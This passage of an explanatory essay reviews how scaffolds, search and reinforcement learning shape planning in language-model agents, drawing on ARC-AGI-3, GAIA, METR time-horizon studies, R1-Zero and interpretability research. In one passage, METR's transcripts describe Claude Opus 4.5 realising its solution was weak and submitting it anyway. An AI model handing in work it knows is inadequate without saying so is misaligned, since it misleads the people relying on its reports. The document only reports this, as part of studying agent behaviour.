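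### Where a computer can check the answer

Search has worked best for language models in fields where f is close to zero. Kambhampati and colleagues pointed to two early examples from Google DeepMind. FunSearch has a language model write programs and runs each one to see how well it does. AlphaGeometry pairs a language model with a symbolic engine that works out geometric proofs.

AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, is the closest relative of AlphaZero. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check step by step. Lean either rejects each attempted step or returns exactly what remains to be proved, so the search has a perfect world model as well as a perfect verifier for finished proofs. It still needs a learned estimate of which unfinished proofs are promising, but a bad estimate only wastes time, because Lean rejects false proofs.

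At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth, together reaching the silver-medal standard. AlphaProof needed up to three days for some problems, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. While working on a problem, AlphaProof also trained itself on variations of it, so search and training both contributed to the result.

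AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind presented in 2025, searches over computer programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores the new version, and the software feeds the best versions back to the model for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method previously known. DeepMind also tested a version that always gave the model the original program instead of the best ones so far. This version did clearly worse, so building on earlier successes improved results beyond what repeated sampling with the same evaluator achieved.

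By 2026, teams of AI agents were working on research problems in mathematics, with their proofs checked by computer. An exact verifier makes such work much easier to divide, because one agent can use another's lemma without having to trust that agent.

However, even an exact checker covers only what someone has written down. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original question. People translated the 2024 olympiad problems for AlphaProof by hand. In the dishwasher example, a program could check that the pump's part number is on the maker's list, the price is under the limit and delivery is due before Friday. It couldn't check whether the pump was the broken part.

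## How much agent software changes what the same model can do

A scaffold usually adds several things to a model at once. AutoGPT came with a planner, a memory, web search and detailed instructions, so no one could tell from its scores which of these helped. Researchers have since tried to measure how much scaffolds change a model's performance, first by reanalysing published results and later by running the same models in different scaffolds. Their estimates range from no detectable difference to a rise from 0% to 97% on a single game.

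### Gains measured in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after its main training run, such as teaching it to use a browser or placing it in a scaffold. The original papers used different benchmarks, and five extra points on a maths test may mean more or less than five on a coding test, so Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p, and scores p* with the technique. If a model without the technique would need training compute C′ to score p*, the gain is C′ / C. A gain of 5 means the technique raises the score as much as using five times the training compute would.

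Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Any extra training they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. Toolformer, for example, is a small model trained to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute.

These numbers fit Herd's expectation of large gains at low cost, but few of the gains came from planning. The largest came from training on human feedback or cleaner data, showing the model worked examples, letting it look up text, and having a verifier choose among its answers. There wasn't enough data to calculate a gain for Tree of Thoughts. The only agent with a calculated gain was Zhou and colleagues' tree search, which had a gain above 10 over a basic prompt on the programming test HumanEval, at about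 80 times the running cost. Most of that gain probably comes from retrying after feedback, since Reflexion did nearly as well without a tree.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. They left open how the gains would change as models grew. Each gain applies only to the task it was estimated for, whereas more training compute tends to help with everything.

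### Three scaffolds on the same questions

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested this directly and registered the predictions in advance. Five models attempted 139 of GAIA's public Level 1 and 2 questions, three times each in each of three scaffolds. The first was the simple ReAct loop. In the second, the model wrote a plan without access to tools, then received a fresh prompt to carry it out. In the third, the model took turns as a planner, an actor that used the tools, and a rater that judged the answer and could request a new plan. Both planning scaffolds have a steering subsystem in Herd's sense, and the third also has an evaluator, the rater.

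The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Level 2. It leaves out runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's programming interface.

| Model | Simple loop | Plan, then execute | Planner, actor and rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 25 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 71 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 82 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 86 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 82 | 78 |

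Opus has the largest gap, at 28 points. The gap falls to 14 points if the runs affected by the fault count as wrong, because all of those runs used one of the two planning scaffolds.

Starace predicted that the gaps would shrink as models became more capable. Within the Claude family, they shrank on the easier Level 1 questions, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, they were 26, 22 and 28. But GPT-5.5, which did best in the simple loop, had a gap of only 6 points. Five models from three companies are too few to separate the effect of capability from that of each company's training methods.

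The 28 points can't all be credited to planning, because the tools also differed. The simple loop had a web browser that the model had to operate itself, while the planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that any comparison with the simple loop measures structure and tools together. All the models also ran with their reasoning mode off, mainly to control costs. Software that makes a model write a plan first probably helps more when the model doesn't reason at length before acting, so the gaps might be smaller in normal use.

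The comparison between the two planning scaffolds is cleaner because they had the same tools. On Level 2, the scores of Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.5 differed between the two by less than the margin of error. Haiku scored 26 points higher with the rater, and Gemini scored 11 points lower. On Level 1, Haiku scored 23% with only a plan, half its 46% in the simple loop, possibly because the prompt told the model to follow the plan and the software had no way to handle a bad one. Comparing the two planning scaffolds shows what a rater and replanning add to a plan, but not what the plan itself adds, because no version had the same tools without a planner.

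### Commercial scaffolds and their costs

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates their time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes half the time. Readers sometimes doubted METR's figures because it used generic scaffolds, while Anthropic and OpenAI had put a lot of work into Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR published a comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a ReAct loop, and of GPT-5 in Codex and in METR's own scaffold, Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and several rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action.

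To test whether the differences could be due to chance, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its results. Claude Code beat the ReAct loop in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

The second comparison is close to a test of steering, since Codex runs a plain loop and Triframe chooses among rated actions. If anything, Triframe did better. But in METR's preliminary runs, Opus 4.5 did better with the plain loop than with Triframe, so the extra structure didn't help both models.

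The transcripts suggest how planning can do harm. The prompts in both Claude Code and Codex encourage to-do lists for long tasks. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR suspects that the model was reluctant to uncheck items it had checked off. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its time horizon. The commercial scaffolds may have been at some disadvantage because people mostly use them interactively and check the work. METR's tests had no user, yet GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering to do more.

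Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found much larger effects, especially on cost. They analysed results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs each model in a general-purpose scaffold and usually also in one built for the benchmark. In the most extreme cases, switching to the specialised scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a given performance level usually falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving is equivalent to roughly two years of progress. After they accounted for price and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model.

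The scaffold's effect often depended on the model. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, the specialised scaffold made every model cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, switching scaffolds helped some models and hurt others. Gundlach and colleagues couldn't separate the contributions of tools, memory, prompts and planning. They also warn that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks, in which case some of the gain comes from the developers' knowledge of the test.

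### Games without instructions

Unlike the questions in GAIA, the games in ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, have no stated goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has at most seven kinds of action, and gets no instructions (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player has to find out what the actions do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier. Of the benchmarks in this section, ARC-AGI-3 requires the most of what Herd considered the strongest kind of steering, in which a system chooses a goal and plans from it.

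The score measures how efficiently the player learns. If a typical first-time human player finishes a level in h actions and the AI takes a actions, the AI scores (h / a)² for that level, capped at 115%. If people take 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and no game can contribute more than 100%.

ARC Prize has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing companies' models, and 55 fully private games for its competition. The public games are easier, and anyone can study them before building a scaffold, so scores on them are not comparable with scores on the semi-private games.

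ARC Prize deliberately used a bare setup for its official scores. It prompted the model to win and carried the model's replies over to later turns, but gave it no tools. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games, 0.5%. At least two of the ten people who tried each game had finished it on their first attempt.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the most common failure of two later models. They detected a local effect, such as an object rotating after a certain action, but were wrong about how the game worked. Adding a planner would not have fixed this, because it would have searched for good moves based on the same mistake.

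ARC Prize had also tested scaffolds before the launch. It hired researchers to build them around three public games, then ran them on the whole public set. A Duke University team's scaffold let the model run Python code to search and analyse the record of its earlier moves. With this scaffold, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but on another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without it.

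The example shows that adding memory, tools and the builders' knowledge of what this kind of game looks like could account for almost all of a model's success in one game and make no difference in another. It doesn't quite support ARC Prize's conclusion that a hand-made scaffold's results on games its builders had seen don't carry over to unseen games, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the builders had received.

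### What memory added

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces part of the problem to the official setup. After every move, the setup deleted the private reasoning of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

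OpenAI turned on one setting that keeps the model's reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

These settings added only memory, with no planner or knowledge of the games. But the restored reasoning included the model's own plans, which the official setup had been discarding, so the gain depended on planning that the model could already do.

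François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted the change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to scaffolds that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but not to general settings that every customer can use. The headline's claim is doubtful because it compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in the official setup.

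ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar test on the semi-private games. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 98.6% in an adapted setup with retained reasoning and compaction. One adapted run at a lower effort scored 99.9%. With reasoning effort set to "none", the adapted setup raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

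TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which combines the effects of a better model and a better setup. In the standard setup, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, so the new model accounts for most of the difference.

The best scores on the semi-private games in the standard setup rose from 0.5% for Opus 4.6 in March to 30.2% for Opus 5 and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 by 22 November, according to *Tycho* (2026). No planner or tools from outside the models contributed to this increase. Some of the increase may come from training on similar games, which ARC Prize believes happened with the two earlier versions of the benchmark.

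Memory also helped agents that already had good tools. The Duke team developed its scaffold further, and *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the result on the public games. It started with coding agents that could write files and run programs, and added a complete log of every move and the board that followed it. With at most 500 moves per game, the log raised the scores of three models by an average of 18 points. GPT-5.5, for example, went from 24.0% to 41.2%.

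The log helped little without tools to search it. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it had the log but could only read files. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, Python raised it to 38.3%, and tools for writing and editing files raised it to 41.2%. The log with only a file reader did about as poorly as the full tools without a log, and the combination did much better than either. Herd predicted this kind of mutual benefit, but between memory and executive prompts rather than memory and tools.

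The same scaffold reached 97.4% with the newer model Claude Fable 5, a longer limit of 2,000 moves, and the better of two runs on most games. A zero on any of the 25 games would have held the average to 96% or less, so Fable 5 must have scored above zero on BP35, where Opus 4.6 had scored zero with the earlier Duke scaffold. The two scaffolds aren't identical, but the stronger model is probably the main reason for the difference.

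*Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) describes a memory that holds procedures as well as facts. The model saves code that worked and can run it again later. From time to time, a separate call to the model rereads the record and corrects the saved notes, code and instructions, much like the executive function Herd wanted scripts to provide. On the public games, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.5% with this scaffold and 8.3% with Hermes, another scaffold that had memory and could run code.

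Karten's scaffold finished fewer levels than Hermes, 64 compared with 70, but it took about 1.5 times as many actions as people on those levels, while Hermes took about 15 times as many. The scaffolds also had different stopping rules, so we can't tell from the difference in score exactly how much the saved procedures and the reviews contributed.

### What planning added

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of what a planner adds. In its scaffold, the model writes a program that predicts what each action will do in the game. The software replays all the recorded moves through this program and reports any wrong predictions so that the model can correct them. The model then chooses a target, and ordinary search code uses the program to look for a sequence of moves that reaches it, without making any real moves. The software carries out the plan one move at a time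 and stops as soon as the game does something the program didn't predict. This is close to Max H's design, except that the language model writes the world modeler while it plays.

On the public games, Schema raised Claude Fable 5's score from 58.7% in Claude Code to 99.2%. Three other model configurations gained between 34 and 41 points over the companies' own coding scaffolds. These gains combine planning, memory, checking tools and the developers' knowledge of the kind of task. Zeng and colleagues then removed one part at a time and ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions:

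| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without the replay check | 62.3% |
| Without the search tools | 59.2% |
| With written notes instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without the check after each move | 52.4% |

The search tools therefore added about 14 points to the score of a system that already had a world model, a memory and ways to check its predictions. In one game level, the player had to carry a symbol past a moving marker before its energy ran out. The version without search had a program that correctly predicted all 252 earlier moves, but it had to work out the route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete version.

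Checking the result of each move helped even more. In another level of the game, the version without this check assumed that refuelling stations could be used more than once. It continued for 42 moves after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Fox and colleagues found large differences between repeated runs of the same agent on these games, so the exact ranking of the removed parts by importance may be partly due to luck.

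The PRO-LONG scaffold has no planner but scored almost as well as Schema, which is evidence against a planner being worth this much. Fox and colleagues limited both scaffolds to 500 moves per game and counted the better of two runs. PRO-LONG scored 82.1% with Fable 5, while Schema scored 84.4% with a mix of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 runs, at about four times the token cost.

The likely explanation is that the models wrote their own planners. In a maze game with two blocks to move, GPT-5.5 used the log to write the game's rules as a program, then wrote a search that found routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra do similar things in the same scaffold. In a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, added the rules of combat and the guards' patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions.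 ARC Prize gives no score for these runs. As in Veedrac's story, the models produced planners because the task needed them, though the scaffold didn't require any.

The agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) scored 58.1% on the public games with GPT-5.5 by writing a program that modeled each game, checking it and planning with it. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) then tested whether requiring such a program helps. The study compared four versions of an agent, all of which could run code. The first had to keep only a written description of the game. The second had to maintain a working program, the third also had to simplify it, and the fourth had to both simplify it and check it against every recorded frame.

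The version with all the requirements scored highest each time, but sometimes only narrowly, and it used far more resources. With GPT-5.5, the written description did better than the program alone. Switching to a better model or a higher reasoning effort often made more difference than switching versions. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the version with only a written description finished every public level in 41% fewer actions than people needed. This shows that a strong model could do well without being required to plan, but planning may still have been necessary, since the model could still write short programs.

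A planner can also go unused. In *Tycho*, a scaffold let its models build a program representing the game and get plans from it. Over twelve runs, the two Claude models asked for such a program once and received one plan.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the plain version lacked. ARC Prize's standard setup deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so restoring it had a large effect. METR compared scaffolds that already had a working loop and suitable tools, which left less to fix. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude Code did exceptionally well with Claude models on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, while METR found no advantage. This apparent conflict has the same cause, because Gundlach and colleagues compared Claude Code mainly with one general-purpose scaffold that makes the model write Python for every action, even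 a web search. They also suggest, without direct evidence, that Anthropic may train Claude inside Claude Code.

The tasks also differ. The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game are fixed and simple enough for a model to write down as a program, and searching with an accurate program finds plans that work. Once the model has discovered the rules, it has nearly the same conditions that made search so strong in chess and Go. GAIA questions, however, depend on real websites, where a planner has to rely on the language model's guesses about what will happen.

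ARC-AGI-3 also exaggerates the value of efficient plans because it squares the ratio of actions. On the level where search cut the actions from 233 to 65, the score would rise almost thirteenfold unless it reached the maximum. On GAIA, both attempts would count as correct. A planner could therefore look very valuable on ARC-AGI-3 and useless on GAIA, even if it saved the same number of steps on both.

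Better models and longer reasoning can replace some of what a scaffold adds. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games of DiG-bench, where the player has to discover hidden rules from short strings of text. At medium reasoning effort, the Schema scaffold raised the number of games the model won from 11 to 19. At high effort the number rose from 16 to 20, and at maximum effort from 19 to 21. The gain shrank partly because only two games were left to win at maximum effort. But the model won as many games at maximum effort without Schema as it did at medium effort with it, so in this test the extra reasoning helped about as much as the scaffold. Starace tested models with reasoning switched off, where a scaffold has the most room to help.

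METR's result is also weaker evidence against scaffolds than it may seem. It covers two models, and time horizon estimates are uncertain enough that a moderate difference could go undetected. METR thought small prompt changes might moderately improve the commercial scaffolds, and doubted that using the version of GPT-5 trained for Codex would more than double the time horizon. A gain of that size would still matter a great deal to a company choosing an agent.

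## Planning learned inside the model

Some people who watched AutoGPT struggle in 2023 expected scaffolds like it to be temporary. They thought developers would train planning into the model, making the separate planner that Herd described unnecessary.

### A disagreement in 2023

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argued that AutoGPT-style agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI because they break a task into pieces that people can understand and inspect. He granted that the more complex agents had added little so far, but thought the trend would make them important fairly soon.

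Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he instead expected "more end-to-end reinforcement learning on complicated environments" and more training on ratings "to internalize agentic computation". In end-to-end training, developers reward the final result and let training find the steps rather than designing them. Habryka knew of no fair example in which handing a subproblem to a separate process, as AutoGPT did, worked better than a good prompt. Existing training also favoured short replies, which encouraged models to plan without writing the plan down.

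Another commenter offered as a counterexample Voyager, a scaffold that plays Minecraft through a language model. Its developers had removed its parts one at a time and found that they mattered. The commenter expected people to keep building such scaffolds because training is expensive. Habryka accepted the example but guessed that OpenAI, if it cared about Minecraft, would mostly use reinforcement learning and need only a little scaffolding.

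Christiano and Habryka made predictions that others could check. Christiano expected widening gaps between a model's instant answers, its answers after reasoning in text, and its answers with tools, but thought end-to-end training would make "at most marginal differences". Habryka guessed that end-to-end training would make a big difference, and that reasoning would gradually move out of the text and into the network.

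### Rewarding only the final answer

The first large public test came in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. OpenAI used the AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it. On the 2024 questions, with one attempt at each, GPT-4o got 9.3% right and o1 got 74.4%. OpenAI credited reinforcement learning with teaching o1 to correct its mistakes, divide hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when stuck, but didn't publish the method.

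DeepSeek published one in January 2025. Its researchers took a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it with reinforcement learning, without first showing it worked examples of good reasoning. The result was R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote a group of answers, and simple rules gave each one a reward r, mainly for a correct final result. Training then used the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

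to adjust the model. If an answer's score was positive, every token in it became more likely, and if it was negative, every token became less likely.

An example with invented numbers shows how rewarding correct answers can teach a model to check its work. Suppose half of its answers include a check, and these are right 40% of the time, while the others are right 25% of the time. The mean reward is 0.325 and the standard deviation is about 0.47. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives answers with a check an average score of +0.16 and the others −0.16. Training therefore makes checking more common, although no rule requires it. The model can learn to plan first, or to abandon a line of work that has stopped making progress, in the same way.

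R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and a revised version of the paper reports a final score of 77.9%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to around ten thousand, and it began to stop partway through and reconsider earlier steps. This is better evidence than the comparison between GPT-4o and o1, because DeepSeek measured the same network before and after training. The method used the group's average reward in place of a critic, so the model learned to plan in text without even the weakest kind of steering on Herd's list.

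Habryka was therefore right that training would matter a great deal, but the reasoning mostly stayed in words, as Christiano had predicted. R1-Zero showed some signs of drift. It mixed languages in its reasoning, and performance fell slightly when DeepSeek later rewarded the model for keeping to one language.

### Whether training creates the planning or finds it

Reinforcement learning can't reward a model for checking its work if the model never does so. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues gave two small models the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a relative of the Game of 24 in which the target number varies. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already checked results, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. Llama caught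 up when the researchers trained it on a few examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, even if the examples ended in wrong answers.

Herd described two of those habits, setting subgoals and working backwards, as the strongest kind of steering. The models had learned them from text written by people, and the rewards made the habits frequent.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the original models, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right. The trained models solved more problems with k = 1, but the original models solved more with k in the hundreds. These results suggest that training made the models much more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, and slightly narrowed the range of what they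 tried. In response, *ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues, argued that longer training on more varied tasks produces solutions that the original model never finds in any number of attempts.

The dispute matters less to Herd's argument than it seems to, because the gain was fast whether a little training released an existing ability (an overhang) or created a new one. But the finding by Yue and colleagues suggests that some of what looks like better planning is greater consistency.

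### Practice with tools

A model needs no outside information to answer an AIME question. To train it for longer tasks, developers put it in an agent loop and reward it after it acts. In the dishwasher example, thousands of copies of the model might practise in a simulated shop. A language model starts with knowledge such as what a part number is, so it succeeds often enough to learn from its successes.

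In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes a second stage of training, after models learn to predict text, that teaches them to write code and solve science problems, among other things. He points out that pretraining loss, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, doesn't depend on this stage. A developer could therefore add a great deal of planning ability to a model without changing its pretraining loss.

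In February 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that writes reports from web sources. OpenAI trained it end to end on difficult browsing tasks and reported that it had learned to plan a series of searches and to backtrack when they failed. It correctly answered 47.6% of the Level 3 questions on GAIA, where AutoGPT had scored zero. Its underlying model and tools were also much better than AutoGPT's, so the training doesn't explain the whole difference.

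Kimi-Researcher, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives a cleaner comparison. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, and Moonshot attributes nearly all of the gain to end-to-end reinforcement learning. The trained agent took an average of 23 reasoning steps per task, without a script specifying what they should be.

### Plans that don't appear in the text

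All of this planning takes place in text, where the model can read its earlier steps. Researchers have also found plans inside networks before any part of the plan appears in the output.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model activated internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it wrote the first word of the second line, then wrote a line that led naturally to "rabbit". The researchers had expected it to improvise each line and look for a rhyme at the end.

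To test whether these features guided the line, the researchers edited them, much as in activation steering. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted an unrelated word, the model often wrote a sensible line leading to that word. This worked in about 70% of 25 poems. The model had chosen the end of the line first and worked back to the words leading up to it, although nobody had designed the network to do this. But the plan covered only one line, and the researchers say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

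Researchers have found longer plans in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on the game with reinforcement learning alone. It had no world model and no search code, although its design let it process each position several times before moving. The network solved more levels when the researchers gave it extra time to compute before its first move, as a program with search would.

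Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues repeated the work in 2024 and noticed that the network sometimes walked in circles on difficult levels. The circling didn't help solve the puzzle directly, but it gave the network more steps in which to compute. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues then found the plan in the network's internal activity. For each square of the board, they could read whether the network planned to push a box off that square, and in which direction. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activity, the network generally followed it.

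The network learned lookahead, in Herd's sense, without any part that a developer had labelled a planner. But the warehouse has simple, fixed rules, and the network practised on a huge number of levels, so this result doesn't show that a language model contains a similar search for ordering a dishwasher pump.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues covers a wider range of tasks but gives much less detail. It states that the choices of any agent that is good at long, varied goals reveal how its environment behaves. The choices reveal more when the agent can handle longer goals. For example, suppose an agent succeeds half as often as the best possible one, and its choices are used to estimate the probability of an event whose true probability is 0.5. If the agent can handle goals of up to 101 steps, the theorem's bound on the error is 0.1. With goals of up to 5 steps, the bound is 0.5, which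 allows any estimate from 0 to 1. An agent that can handle only short goals may therefore have learned very little about what its actions do.

The theorem also assumes a simple world with fixed rules, and it doesn't show that the agent plans. A policy could have learned the right response to every situation during training, and the experimenter could still recover the probabilities from its choices. Only experiments like those on the rhymes and the Sokoban network can show that a model computes a plan and then uses it.

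### The growth of time horizons

METR's time horizons best show how far all this training has taken agents. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on two existing collections of tasks and 66 new, shorter ones, then gave the same tasks to models. The best models at the time had a horizon of about an hour. According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

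Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year. Going from one hour to 27 in the 20 months between the two publications takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, which is a little slower. The two figures come from different tasks, so the difference in pace may not mean much.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30, so some of the early growth was easy to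 achieve. That doesn't explain the growth since March 2025, when horizons were already longer than 30 minutes.

Scaffolds probably account for little of the growth in models' time horizons. METR compared its own fairly simple scaffolds with the commercial ones and found no significant difference. Even if a better scaffold doubled a model's horizon, that would account for only one of the nearly five doublings.

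The rest is harder to divide between reinforcement learning and other improvements, such as larger models and better data. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) compares the current tenfold annual growth with growth of about threefold before 2024. It predicts that the pace will drop again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly. If the older sources of progress kept their pace and reinforcement learning supplied the rest, reinforcement learning would account for about half of the doublings. This estimate is crude because a better starting model also learns more from the same training.

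The pattern across subjects supports it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and developers have concentrated their training. It found no clear acceleration on a test that gave models no outside tools, though data for that test were limited. METR's latest tasks included some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

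Work inside AI companies is less tidy than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own work with estimates extrapolated from METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Such a large gap is hard to explain by measurement alone, and it suggests that planning learned on checkable tasks transfers only partly to work without a written definition of success. Search added from outside the model had the same weakness because it also depended on a reliable judge.

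### Training a model inside its scaffold

So far, testers have been able to swap the model and the scaffold separately, but developers increasingly train one to fit the other. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic trains Claude inside Claude Code and adjusts the scaffold to suit the model. They suggest that models trained this way might work less well in other companies' scaffolds, and they found that one programming scaffold lowered some models' scores.

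In September 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5 trained specifically for Codex. Two months later it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it described as its first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. The scaffold triggers compaction, but a model trained with it can learn what to write down before the history disappears, and neither the trigger nor the learned skill is much use without the other.

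If a model was trained with a planner, switching off the planner and keeping everything else the same is no longer a fair test of how much the planner steers it. If a company trains a model with a to-do list and its score falls by ten points when a tester removes the list, some of the drop may come from losing the planner and some from the unfamiliar setup. The test can also miss the planner's effect. If the score doesn't change, the list may be worthless, or the model may have learned to keep the list in its reasoning.

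### Whether trained planning counts as added steering

The evidence is against the idea that capable agents need a separate module. The argument's first premise, that language models lack steering, fairly described the models of early 2023, although they could write plans on request. It doesn't describe a model trained by carrying out thousands of tasks from start to finish. Adding a planner to such a model is often redundant, as several of the ARC-AGI-3 results suggested.

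Goals in trained models may still be explicit, depending on what the word means. These models mostly lack a component that a developer wrote to hold the goal, like the one in BabyAGI. But a goal can also be called explicit if the system represents it in a form that someone can find and change, with the behaviour changing to match. "Rabbit" was an explicit goal in this sense, as were the routes in the Sokoban network, and a plan written out in a model's reasoning often is too. Unlike an added module, the part of a trained model that steers its behaviour has no clear boundary, so developers can no longer switch it off separately.

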